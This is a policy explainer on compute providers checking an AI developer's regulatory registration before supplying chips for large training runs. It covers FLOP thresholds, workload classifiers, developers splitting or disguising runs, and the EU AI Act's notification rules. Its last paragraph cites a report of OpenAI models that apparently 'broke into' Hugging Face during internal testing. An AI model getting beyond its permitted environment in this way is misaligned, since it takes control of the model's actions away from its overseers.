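# Checking an AI Developer's Regulatory Registration Before Supplying Compute for a Large Training Run

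## What the check is and who proposed it

A registration check is a proposed step in renting out AI chips. Before supplying enough chips to train a very large model, the provider would ask the customer to prove that the relevant regulator knows about the work or, where the law requires it, has approved it. Policy researchers and at least one large cloud company worked towards the idea in 2023 and 2024, when governments were starting to write rules for AI developers but had few ways to find out who ignored them.

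In outline, when a developer orders chips for some months, the supplier would work out whether that many chips, running for that long, could support a training run large enough to trigger a legal duty. If they could, the supplier would ask for proof of regulatory status, such as a receipt, a registration number, a letter from the regulator, or a signed digital credential. It would then confirm the proof with someone other than the customer, if such a source exists. After that, it would supply the chips, hold the order until the papers arrive, or turn the customer away. The supplier never needs to read the customer's code or data, which is a good part of the idea's appeal.

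The supplier is a *compute provider*, a company that supplies large numbers of AI chips to customers or to its own AI teams, usually as a cloud service. A *training run* is the continuous computation in which an AI model learns from data; developers call the large first stage pre-training. The size of a run is usually measured in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies.

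President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) calls the first living example of such a threshold. President Trump revoked the order on taking office. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from US representative Lori Trahan, uses 10^26 and counts operations from both the original training run and any later fine-tuning, so a developer could cross the threshold after the original run has ended.

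*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a run of 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips working for 90 days. The estimate multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, their utilisation (the share of peak speed they reach, here 34%) and the number of seconds. The total implies a peak of about 6.3 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip. Nvidia quotes nearer 10^15 for the fastest H100 in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and at that speed about 38,000 chips would be enough. Very few customers of any provider could place an order of either size, so the check would leave nearly all customers unaffected.

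### What a notification, registration, filing or licence proves

"Proof of status" covers four different things, and a provider learns something different from each.

A *notification* tells a regulator about a model or a run and needs no approval. A receipt for it proves at most that the message arrived. A *registration* is an entry in the regulator's record, usually with an identifier that others can cite, so it also proves that the regulator can find the developer or the model again. A *filing* is the submission of required information to an authority. One example is the Chinese procedure called bei'an, which ends in a published number. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) describes it as mandatory for algorithmic services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people. The number proves that the provider submitted its papers and that the authority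 took them. A *licence* is permission that the regulator can refuse or withdraw, and the activity is unlawful without it. Of the four, only a licence by its nature proves that an authority considered the case and decided in the developer's favour.

None of the first three shows that a model is safe. A developer can notify a regulator, truthfully and on time, about a model that later fails every safety test. Some governments may attach an assessment to a registration or a filing, but then the information about safety is in the assessment, and the number only shows that the assessment took place. Even for a licence, a regulator can judge little more than the developer's plans, security and record before a training run starts, because there is no finished model to assess.

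A provider can ask for a licence only if a licensing system exists. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing as four separate regimes and finds practical difficulties with each. The policy brief on the same work, Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), warns that licensing needs a dedicated agency, clear eligibility criteria and standards for evaluating models before they reach the market, all of which would take months, if not years, to set up. Licensing could also leave the market to a few rich companies. According to the brief, many of these concerns also apply to registration, though a regulator that only keeps a list has far less to build than one that must decide who may train models.

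### Where the idea came from

Microsoft, which itself rents out AI chips, proposed something close to the check in a May 2023 white paper, *Governing AI*. The company endorsed licences for the most capable models, with advance notification of large training runs among the conditions, and wanted data centres to be licensed too. Data-centre operators that knew their customers could then "help regulators get comfortable" that developers held the licences they needed. One way to do this, Microsoft suggested, was to report to a regulator any use of compute that looked like a large training run. Such a report would alert the regulator but would not make the sale depend on whether the customer had a licence.

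Two months later, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) introduced the demand for evidence. It proposed that governments keep national registries of large generative models, starting with those slightly more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Developers would have to disclose each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities in confidence, but would not have to hand over the model itself. The penalty for inadequate or deceptive disclosure would be at least de-registration.

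The authors also proposed that governments make it unlawful to deploy an unregistered model or use its services. Because the ban would apply to buyers as well as developers, buyers would have their own reasons to check. The authors expected that users, customers and service providers could ask a developer for evidence of registration. They compared this with company registration, which gives a business some confidence that a firm it deals with is not a sham.

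Hadfield and colleagues wrote that most compliance would come from people who mean no harm, and that the rule would be useful because it would expose the few who went out of their way to avoid it. This also seems the best argument for a check at the point of sale. A developer that wants to stay unseen has to lie to the provider, split its order or buy elsewhere, and each of those leaves more of a trace than not registering.

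Their ban, however, applied only to deployment and use, which come after training, so a chip company could still have supplied the training run that produced an unregistered model. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more detailed design, but it too required registration before deployment.

Heim and colleagues shifted the question to the supply of compute for two reasons. Governments depended largely on what AI companies chose to report about themselves, and chips are physical things that a government can detect, count and keep from people. Two of them had already argued in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) that providers should have to identify their customers. The 2024 paper sets out four roles that a provider could play for a regulator.

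As a *securer*, the provider guards its buildings, machines and networks to prevent the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that define the model. As a *record keeper*, it keeps information that it mostly already has for billing, such as who used how many chips and for how long. Being a *verifier* takes more effort, because the provider must actively check a customer's identity or whether the work on its machines matches what the customer declared. As an *enforcer*, it restricts or cuts off access. Airlines already do much of this for governments when they keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding.

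Heim and colleagues first describe the registration check as a form of verification. If a law required developers to notify the government before training above a threshold, a provider could demand proof of the notification before giving access to compute. Under enforcement, they describe a stricter version in which regulation could require providers to withhold compute for an above-threshold run until the developer proves that it has taken the proper steps, including notifying the government and obtaining approvals.

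In the softer version, the provider itself makes proof of notification a term of business, and a customer who dislikes it can try another provider. In the harder version, the government makes the rule, so other providers have to ask for proof too, at least within the same country. American states have so far put no such duty on providers. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act put duties only on model developers, whereas California's failed S.B. 1047 would have put some on compute providers too.

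The check therefore combines three roles. The provider needs its own records to judge whether an order is large enough to require the check, it verifies when it confirms the proof, and it enforces when it withholds the chips. Heim and colleagues want to keep verification and enforcement distinct, because a provider may have to act on a tip from law enforcement without having verified anything, and because a violation need not lead to a cut-off. By the same reasoning, a provider that receives no proof of status could either refuse the order or supply the chips and tell the regulator.

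The check is technically one of the easier things anyone has asked compute providers to do. Heim and colleagues rate closing a customer's account as highly feasible and establishing their identity as likely feasible. They contrast these with verifying what code or data a run uses, which in 2024 a provider could not do without inspecting the workload.

The proposal takes up little more than two sentences of a long paper, which presents it as a conceptual model and not as a finished policy. For the enforcing role in general, the paper lists three things still to be done: write formal rules on when a developer may have compute at a given scale, set up formal channels between providers and regulators, and settle how authority is divided between government and industry. The missing channel is probably the most awkward gap for a registration check, because a provider that receives a PDF stating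 that a developer has notified the US Department of Commerce has nobody to call to confirm it.

Some developers train models on computers that they own or that a close partner built for them. Google trains models in data centres it builds for itself, and OpenAI developed GPT-4 on a supercomputer that Microsoft had built in Iowa exclusively for OpenAI's use. Heim and colleagues count such arrangements as compute provision, so that a company cannot escape the rules by calling its use internal. They concede that when provider and developer are one firm, or close partners, both gain from fast progress and have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports. They propose outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and, in time, rules that force some independence between the two. The check works best when a developer rents from an unrelated provider, but they found the most advanced research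 happening at or with the largest cloud companies.

### Five questions for any scheme

Neither proposal specifies what kind of status a provider would check, and the check's usefulness depends heavily on this. Five questions help distinguish the possibilities.

1. Does the status exist before training starts? If a developer registers a finished model, it has nothing to show when it orders the chips. The provider could at best collect a promise to register later.

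2. Does it name a company, a model or a run? Proof that names only the company would pass every order the company ever places, including the one it told nobody about. Proof that names a run fits the order much better, but the developer needs a new one each time, and somebody has to match it to a particular set of chips and dates. The difference is a live one in Washington: the FRONTIER Act as introduced, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, would make large developers register, whereas the 2023 proposal was for a registry of models.

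3. Can an outsider see it? Hadfield and colleagues wanted disclosures to stay confidential in order to protect trade secrets. A confidential registry can still publish a bare list of names, or answer yes or no to a provider's enquiry. If it does neither, the provider has only the developer's word and whatever document the developer chooses to send.

4. Can it lapse, or can the regulator withdraw it? A run of 10^26 FLOP takes months, and proof that was good on the day of signing may be worthless by the eighth week. De-registration works as a penalty on a developer in the middle of a run only if the provider hears of it. On the other hand, a status that never ends is easy to check once and tells the provider nothing about the developer's conduct since.

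5. Is the developer legally bound to have it? Where no duty exists, a missing receipt is no sign of wrongdoing, and a provider that insisted on one would turn away customers who had broken no law. The same difficulty comes up customer by customer even where there is a duty. Heim and colleagues give the example of a developer that uses a great deal of compute to train several smaller models, none of which reaches the threshold. That developer has no notification to show and owes none, so the provider has to judge whether the account is true before the absence of proof means anything.

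## Which training runs a provider could identify

The size and length of an order limit how much training a customer could do with it. The provider will find it harder to tell whether the customer will use the capacity for one large training run. It has to rely on what the customer declares and, once the work has begun, on what its own machines record.

### How much training an order could support

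The figure of 60,000 H100s for a run of 10^26 operations came from this formula:

training compute (FLOP) = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends this formula to regulators because it is simple, works for any training method and reveals little about the model.

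An order for 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second (about the speed of an Nvidia H100 in 16-bit arithmetic), yields about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day if the training software keeps the chips at 40% of that peak. The customer would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days and 10^26 in about 289. Erben and colleagues put the usual length of a large run at two to four months, so this order could easily produce a model above the lower threshold but probably not one above the higher. They also give 20% to 60% of peak as the normal range for language models. The same order would take 58 days to reach 10^25 FLOP at 20% and 19 days at 60%.

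Clusters have since become much larger. The AI company xAI had 100,000 H100s at one site in Memphis by July 2024, and according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The chips are faster too. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100, peaks at about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. For Rubin, which Nvidia scheduled for the second half of 2026, Tom's Hardware gives a training speed of 3.5 × 10^16 FLOP per second, though in four-bit arithmetic, which is faster and less exact.

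| Order | FLOP per day at 40% utilisation | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s, 16-bit | 3.5 × 10^23 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 Blackwells, 16-bit | 8.6 × 10^24 | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 100,000 Rubins, four-bit | 1.2 × 10^26 | 2 hours | 20 hours |

The Rubin row is an upper bound, because a developer would probably struggle to train a whole model in four-bit arithmetic while keeping the chips at 40% of their peak. But a provider usually cannot see in advance which number format a customer will use, and its assumption about the format can affect the result more than any other term in the formula. To reach 10^25 operations within 90 days, a customer needs about 3,200 H100s, or about 1,300 Blackwells in 16-bit arithmetic. If the provider assumes four-bit arithmetic on Rubin, 92 chips are enough, little more than one rack of 72.

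Erben and colleagues advise regulators to assume the smallest format when a chip runs jobs in several formats at once, and to accept the resulting overestimate. If a provider did this for every order, a check at 10^25 would cover any firm that rents a couple of racks, instead of only a few very large customers. The rule would therefore have to specify which format and utilisation to assume, or two providers could reach opposite answers about the same order.

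A regulator can check the result against a second formula, but a provider usually cannot, because developers tend to guard the size of the model and of its training data. In this formula, training compute is roughly 6 × active parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed count. Meta used 16,384 H100s, which would take about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The two formulas usually agree to within a factor of two.

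### The same chips can do other work

A customer with 10,000 chips might spend a month on one large training run, train fifty small models, or use the chips for *inference*, which means running a finished model to answer users. Heim and colleagues call the total capacity of an order the customer's compute budget. No single job within the order can exceed this budget. If the budget is below the threshold, the provider can let the order through, as long as the customer is not doing part of the same training elsewhere. If the budget exceeds the threshold, the provider knows only that a reportable run is possible.

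Even that gives a provider little new information about its largest customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Together, at 40% utilisation, these chips would pass 10^26 FLOP in under two days. But about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If most research compute also went to experiments in 2025, final training runs used less than a quarter of OpenAI's total compute that year.

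So the provider has to ask the customer what the compute is for. Heim and colleagues sketch a procedure in which the provider first lists the hardware configurations on which a frontier run would be practical. Most providers offer only a few of these. A customer who orders one passes an identity check and declares the intended use, and the provider later compares the declaration with the work it observes. If the customer declares anything other than a run above the threshold, the provider could supply the chips on condition that the customer contacts it before changing plans.

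A declaration is easy to collect, and a false one gives the provider grounds to end the contract. Besides whether the compute is for training or inference, the provider needs to know the planned total across all suppliers and how much compute has already gone into the model. Some developers will hesitate to tell this to a cloud company that trains competing models. Others will not yet know the planned total. Erben and colleagues place infrastructure planning 3 to 12 months before training starts, when a developer has only an approximate idea of the model's size.

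### What billing, power and network data reveal

Billing records are the most reliable evidence. Heim and colleagues consider them very difficult or impossible for a customer to falsify. Providers also measure a cluster's power draw and the traffic between its machines, because engineers need this data to keep the service running well. Some providers also record how busy each chip and its memory are. A customer can distort these technical readings by changing how its software runs, but this would probably slow its work.

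Together, the readings can distinguish the main types of job. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to occupy tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant load, with regular traffic among the chips and very little to the outside internet. Inference, by contrast, depends on a steady exchange with users. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that training keeps thousands of chips near their rated power for days or months, while the power drawn by inference rises and falls at random.

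The readings can also narrow down the size of a job. Heim and colleagues call the result of the formula above a theoretical budget, because the formula assumes the utilisation. An empirical estimate instead uses measurements, such as each chip's operation count, memory traffic or power consumption. Power is the roughest measure, because it does not rise in proportion to the work done. Even a good empirical estimate is still an upper bound, because some of the operations may belong to another job.

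Since providers do not look at a customer's code or data, they cannot tell which model the customer is training, on what data, or whether the run started from scratch or continued an older model. A registration check could therefore miss a developer who shows a valid receipt for one model and then trains another on the same chips, because the billing, power and network records could look the same. Newer chips such as the H100 have a protected mode that could eventually let customers prove chosen facts about their code without revealing the rest. According to Heim and colleagues, nobody had fully validated this for production use as of 2024.

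### How well detectors recognise training

A workload classifier is software that uses such readings to sort jobs by type. The classifiers that existed in 2024 were promising but far from ready for use in commercial data centres. One had reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing between AI jobs with ten different model designs on a research cluster at MIT. Heim and colleagues warned that researchers had mostly produced the test jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error meant a false report to a regulator. Errors matter less in a registration check, because the provider could first ask the customer about an alarm.

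Three papers from 2026 have considerably improved the evidence. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) sampled nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work. Over five rounds, they then disguised training runs and retrained the classifier. The detection rate on new disguises fell as low as 43% in the worst case, where the evader knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked. Training spread over several chips was easier to detect, with a detection rate of at least 99.6%.

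There is a physical reason to expect such results to last. Adjusting a model's parameters takes about twice as much computation as running the model, so training on a given amount of text needs about three times the energy of inference. A customer can spread that energy use out or train less, but cannot avoid it. The study's main weakness is that its largest tests used eight data-centre chips, while a frontier run uses tens of thousands.

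Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 instead of relying on the chip's own reports. From five-second recordings, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. This method requires physical access to each monitored machine, so it is unlikely to be practical for checking every tenant. But the operator cannot forge the reading, so it would suit a regulator that does not trust the data centre's owner.

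*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect training from the power draw of a whole facility. In a large run, the chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, and the building's power draw rises and falls with them. Requests from many separate users produce no such common rhythm. In simulations, the method caught at least 96% of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute windows. That rate would mean about three false alarms a day at a site that trains nothing, so a practical system has to combine many windows. Over a full day, the method caught at least 87% of runs under the best disguise that Kimpson and colleagues found, with false alarms in 0.1% of cases. In small training tests, that disguise roughly doubled to quadrupled the compute needed. But they had no measurements from a real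 facility of this kind, and other work with a similar rhythm also sets off the detector.

All of these methods need chips that are already running. Before a sale, the provider has only the order, the customer's history and the declaration, so it cannot use a classifier to decide whether to ask for proof of status. Some days later, a classifier's results can suggest that a customer who declared inference is training. The contract would need a clause that lets the provider ask for proof then, and pause the work if none comes.

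### Training that continues after the first run

The compute total that a law counts may include more than pre-training. After pre-training, developers commonly use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that led to success. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training with one provider and 3 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning with another. The model exceeds 10^25 FLOP under a rule that adds the two stages, although neither order does so alone. With the 10,000 chips from the first example, the second stage would take about nine days, and the second provider would see a modest, unremarkable order.

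Reinforcement learning is also harder to recognise because the model produces many attempts between updates, which makes much of the work resemble inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation, and that classifiers may lose accuracy as the two converge. The high scores above came mostly from more conventional training, so they probably overstate the classifiers' accuracy somewhat.

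A provider can measure how much work its chips did, but Erben and colleagues point out that it cannot tell how much of that work went to each training technique. This is a problem if a law counts only some of the computation behind a model, and it is partly why they recommend that a legal definition avoid excluding particular techniques. Only the developer knows a model's whole history, so a provider that continues training begun elsewhere has to ask how much compute was used earlier. A written answer has some value, but the provider cannot verify it from its own records.

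### Orders divided among several providers

A developer can also split one run among several providers, in sequence or simultaneously, so that each sees an order below the threshold. Researchers call this *compute structuring*, after the practice of splitting bank transfers to avoid a report. Using several providers is not in itself a sign of bad faith. OpenAI, for example, rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

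Heim and colleagues thought that a well-placed threshold would deter most structuring. If the threshold lies just above today's best models and the next generation needs ten times as much compute, a developer would have to find more than ten providers to stay below it everywhere. The deterrent is weaker for a run only slightly above the threshold, which can be split between two providers. If the threshold stays fixed while chips improve, splitting a run to stay below it also becomes easier each year. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) adds that newer training methods, in which separate clusters exchange data less often, make it significantly more feasible to split a run across providers at the same time.

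The usual remedy is to pool the totals. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose that providers report large jobs to one another or to a central body, using a customer identifier instead of a name. A job needs a closer look if the customer declares it as training, or if its total compute, its speed or the bandwidth between its machines exceeds a set value. Whoever holds the pooled reports then adds up each customer's suspected training jobs, whether they run one after another or run at the same time and exchange large amounts of data.

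Their second test is a limit on computing speed. A customer can split a run into small consecutive jobs, but it still needs fast hardware to finish in time. Seferis and Fist would set the limit so low that a customer below it would need three or four years to train a frontier model, which would be out of date by then. For a run of 10^26 FLOP over three years, the limit is about 10^18 FLOP per second, or about 2,600 H100s at 40% utilisation. The first test adds up the compute of small jobs, so they suggest that providers start recording jobs at 10^24 FLOP when the legal threshold is 10^26. A customer with 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in a month.

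The proposal would therefore collect data on many companies that never come near the threshold. Seferis and Fist accept this because they would rather inspect a harmless job than miss a dangerous one. They argue for the scheme from stated assumptions and did not test it on real cloud records. They acknowledge that it fails when training is split into parts that barely need to communicate.

Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host a frontier run, which looks doubtful for the lower thresholds. They may be right about the very largest clusters. Epoch AI calculates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) tracked 209 companies that rent out AI chips. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs only 18 racks of Blackwells for 90 days, and surely more than ten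 of those companies can supply a share of that. A pool of the biggest providers would cover most of the capacity but miss the sellers that an evasive customer would be most likely to choose.

If providers share a developer's total, a rise in it can reveal that a new model is coming, and Heim and colleagues warn that providers who exchange such details may face problems under competition law. A regulator could avoid most of these problems by collecting the figures and returning only an alert, though it would need staff, secure systems and a legal basis. It would also have to recognise when several subsidiaries belong to the same customer, so the pooled figures could be no more reliable than the identity checks behind them.

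### Developers that own their chips

A check at the point of sale assumes a sale. Epoch AI's estimates for five leading developers show how often there is one.

| Developer | H100 equivalents in use, December 2025 (90% interval) | Main owner of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | Cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | Cloud companies |
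| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | Its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | xAI itself, before SpaceX acquired it |

OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their compute, account for about 48% of the total by the middle estimates. The laboratories inside Google and Meta account for 42%, and SpaceXAI for the remaining 10%. These figures are only a rough guide to training compute, because they include experiments and inference and have wide uncertainty intervals. But an ordinary customer check would probably cover about half of frontier compute, and some of the cloud companies serving that half have invested in the developers they supply.

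The division between owned and rented compute keeps changing. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic was planning to buy a large number of TPUs, Google's AI chips, in 2026. SpaceX has begun renting capacity to Anthropic and Google. If a rule covered only rentals, Anthropic would have to show proof of status for work on SpaceX's machines but not for the same work on its own.

If internal use counts as compute provision, as Heim and colleagues propose, the division that runs the data centres has to obtain proof of status from the division that trains the models. This takes little effort and leaves a dated, named record that a company would be embarrassed to falsify. But both divisions still belong to one company and share its interests. Heim and colleagues compare the problem to corporations running their own banks, and also suggest direct inspections.

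An outside power meter of the kind Kimpson and colleagues simulate could help an inspector who does not trust the operator's logs. It would be most informative at a site that claims to do no training. At a company that trains models all year, the inspector already knows that training is happening and needs the total compute used for each model. The regulator has to question the developer directly to get that figure, so the compute provider adds little as an intermediary.

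### Providers in other countries

A government can impose the check only on providers within its reach, so a developer may be able to avoid it by renting elsewhere. This is a serious limit for the EU. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 75% of data centres lie outside Europe, so the EU would have to enforce its law abroad or rely on partners such as the United States. An American rule would reach much further. *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, by the commentator Poleg, charts Epoch AI's data on notable models and shows that the United States and China account for nearly all frontier training compute. But the chart assigns models to countries, and a developer can train a model in a data centre abroad.

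Heim and colleagues fear that a country acting alone would push risky projects, and some ordinary business, to places with fewer rules. They discuss giving countries access to the most advanced chips only if they adopt similar oversight, which is possible as long as the United States and its allies control the manufacture of those chips. They concede that this could hurt the American chip industry and weaken the lead the plan depends on. A milder arrangement would let a provider report to the government of the customer's home country, if that country is an ally. This would ease disputes over privacy but leave out the countries least inclined to cooperate.

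Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version for Europe, in which a developer asks its cloud provider for usage records and gives them to the regulator as evidence of compliance. No foreign provider would have to enforce European law, and the regulator would gain a source other than the developer's own account. The scheme would not reveal a run that a developer is hiding, because that developer would not ask for the records.

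## The EU's notification duty for systemic-risk models

The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, about their largest models, in some cases before training has finished. A developer that orders chips for such a model may therefore have a notification to show the company that supplies them. The Commission handles these models through its AI Office. The Act calls the developer the "provider", meaning the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The notification rules put no duty on the compute provider.

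### Which models require notice

Article 51 of the Act creates a class of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models). A model belongs to the class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A general-purpose model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total, which helps because nobody can measure the capabilities of a model that does not exist yet. The European Commission can adjust this threshold. Before it issued guidelines on these rules, the Commission estimated that training a model of this size cost tens of millions of euros and wrote that only a handful of companies trained such models. The number of companies is probably higher now that chips are so much faster.

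The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets the AI Act. They do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

Only a general-purpose model can belong to the systemic-risk class, regardless of how much compute its training used. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can do only one narrow task falls outside the definition, and the Commission's guidelines give transcription, chess and weather forecasting as examples. A customer training a weather model therefore does not have to notify the Commission, even if it orders a very large amount of compute.

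The Commission treats a model's life as beginning at the start of the large pre-training run and everything the same developer does to it afterwards as part of that model, so later training counts towards the model's total compute. Developers must track their actual and expected compute throughout. The developer in the earlier example, which split pre-training and reinforcement learning between two compute providers, would therefore have to notify the Commission, even though neither order reached the threshold.

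The rule is looser for a company that adapts someone else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company takes on a developer's duties only if the adaptation uses more than one-third of the compute that went into the original. If the original took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, one-third is 1.2 × 10^25. A company could use 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to adapt it, which is above the 10^25 threshold, without having to give notice. A compute provider that asked for proof of notification with every order above 10^25 FLOP would be asking this customer for a document the law doesn't require.

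The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of 60 independent experts, and it judges the model by criteria in an annex to the Act. Such designations matter little for a registration check before training, because the Commission would normally need to know that a model exists and roughly what it can do before designating it.

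### When notice is due

The European Commission's *Article 52* page states that the developer must notify "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". The second starting point is the relevant one for a check at the point of sale, because it can require notice before training begins.

The Act's preamble notes that developers allocate compute in advance and so can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. In its guidelines, the Commission concludes that developers should estimate the total training compute before they start the large pre-training run. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, they should notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks at most.

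Suppose a developer plans a model with 400 billion parameters and wants to train it on 15 trillion tokens. The formula that uses the size of the model and its data gives:

6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The 10,000 H100s from the earlier example perform about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day, so the run would take about 103 days. If the developer makes its estimate on the day the run starts and then uses the full two weeks to notify, the notice would be on time even though between 13% and 14% of the training would already be complete.

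If the duty began only once the model had met the threshold, the delay would be much longer. The model would pass 10^25 FLOP on day 29, and the developer could send its notice as late as day 43, with about 42% of the training done.

At 40% utilisation, a faster cluster of 100,000 Blackwells could finish the same run in a little over four days, so a developer that made its estimate on the first morning could complete pre-training about ten days before the two-week deadline. The rule requires notice "without delay", so a developer that already has the figure can hardly justify taking the full two weeks. But a compute provider is badly placed to dispute what counts as delay.

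Few developers will wait until just before the run to estimate its compute. A company that books 10,000 chips for more than three months has usually worked out roughly what it will do with them. The further the planned compute is from the threshold, the less the estimate's precision matters. Our developer's estimate could be three times too high and the run would still exceed 10^25 FLOP, so it knows early that it will have to notify. A developer that plans for 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP may not know whether it has to notify until the run is well under way. The duty therefore tends to take effect earliest for the biggest runs, which makes it easier to check their registration before supplying compute.

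It will often be too early for a compute provider to ask for proof of notification when the customer signs the order. The compute provider could instead set a deadline in the contract, such as two weeks after training starts, and keep the right to suspend access to the chips if no proof has arrived by then. That deadline would be useless for a cluster that can finish the training run in a few days, so the compute provider would have to ask for proof before switching the chips on. This would exceed the legal requirement only if the developer made its estimate less than two weeks earlier, and even then nothing in Article 52 prevents the developer from notifying sooner.

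### What a notice contains, and how a developer can contest the classification

In its guidelines, the Commission asks developers to state in the notice the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, and to describe how they arrived at it, including any approximations. In the example, the developer would write 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and explain the multiplication. The Commission does not ask for the name of the compute provider, the location of the chips or the starting date of the run.

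If a customer shows its compute provider a copy of the notice, the provider can compare the compute total in the notice with the size of the order. An order of 10,000 H100s for 103 days fits a total of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP quite well. If the total were 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the customer might have ordered spare capacity or might be showing the notice for a different model. The provider could not tell which from the comparison alone, but it would have a reason to ask.

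A developer can argue in the notice that its model, although above the threshold, exceptionally presents no systemic risk and so does not belong in the class. The burden of proof is on the developer. The usual argument would be that the model is weaker than its compute suggests, and the Commission expects benchmark results to support this, or forecasts of them if training is not finished. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards make a capable model harmless, because the risks that call for the safeguards are still there.

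Contesting the classification does not suspend any duties. If the Commission rejects the developer's arguments, the model counts as a systemic-risk model from the date it met the condition. If the Commission accepts them, the model stops being classified that way on the day the developer hears of the decision. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, or if the Commission based its decision on incomplete or misleading information.

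Under this procedure, a developer that accepts its model's classification may have less documentation to show a compute provider than one that contests it. If a developer contests the classification, the Commission eventually issues a reasoned decision, which would be strong evidence that the regulator knows about the model. A developer that accepts the classification gets no decision, because Article 52 does not require the Commission to answer an uncontested notice.

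Article 52 also does not require a developer to wait for the Commission's reply before starting or continuing training. A compute provider that withheld chips until the Commission replied would be adding an approval step that the Act does not contain.

### Models that stay off the EU market

The Act covers only models that a developer places on the EU market, which means making them available there for the first time in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays. Offering a model through online access or as a download counts. The developer's location does not matter under the Commission's guidelines. A Californian company that trains in Texas must give notice if it intends to sell the model in Europe, while a company in Paris that trains a model solely for customers in Asia may not have to.

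IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Read literally, this could exclude every model in its first training run, since none is on the market yet.

*欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, treats this as a structural gap in the law. Its main example is the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing them internally. According to the article, it is open to interpretation whether the Act's safety duties applied to those models, because lawmakers had finished products in mind.

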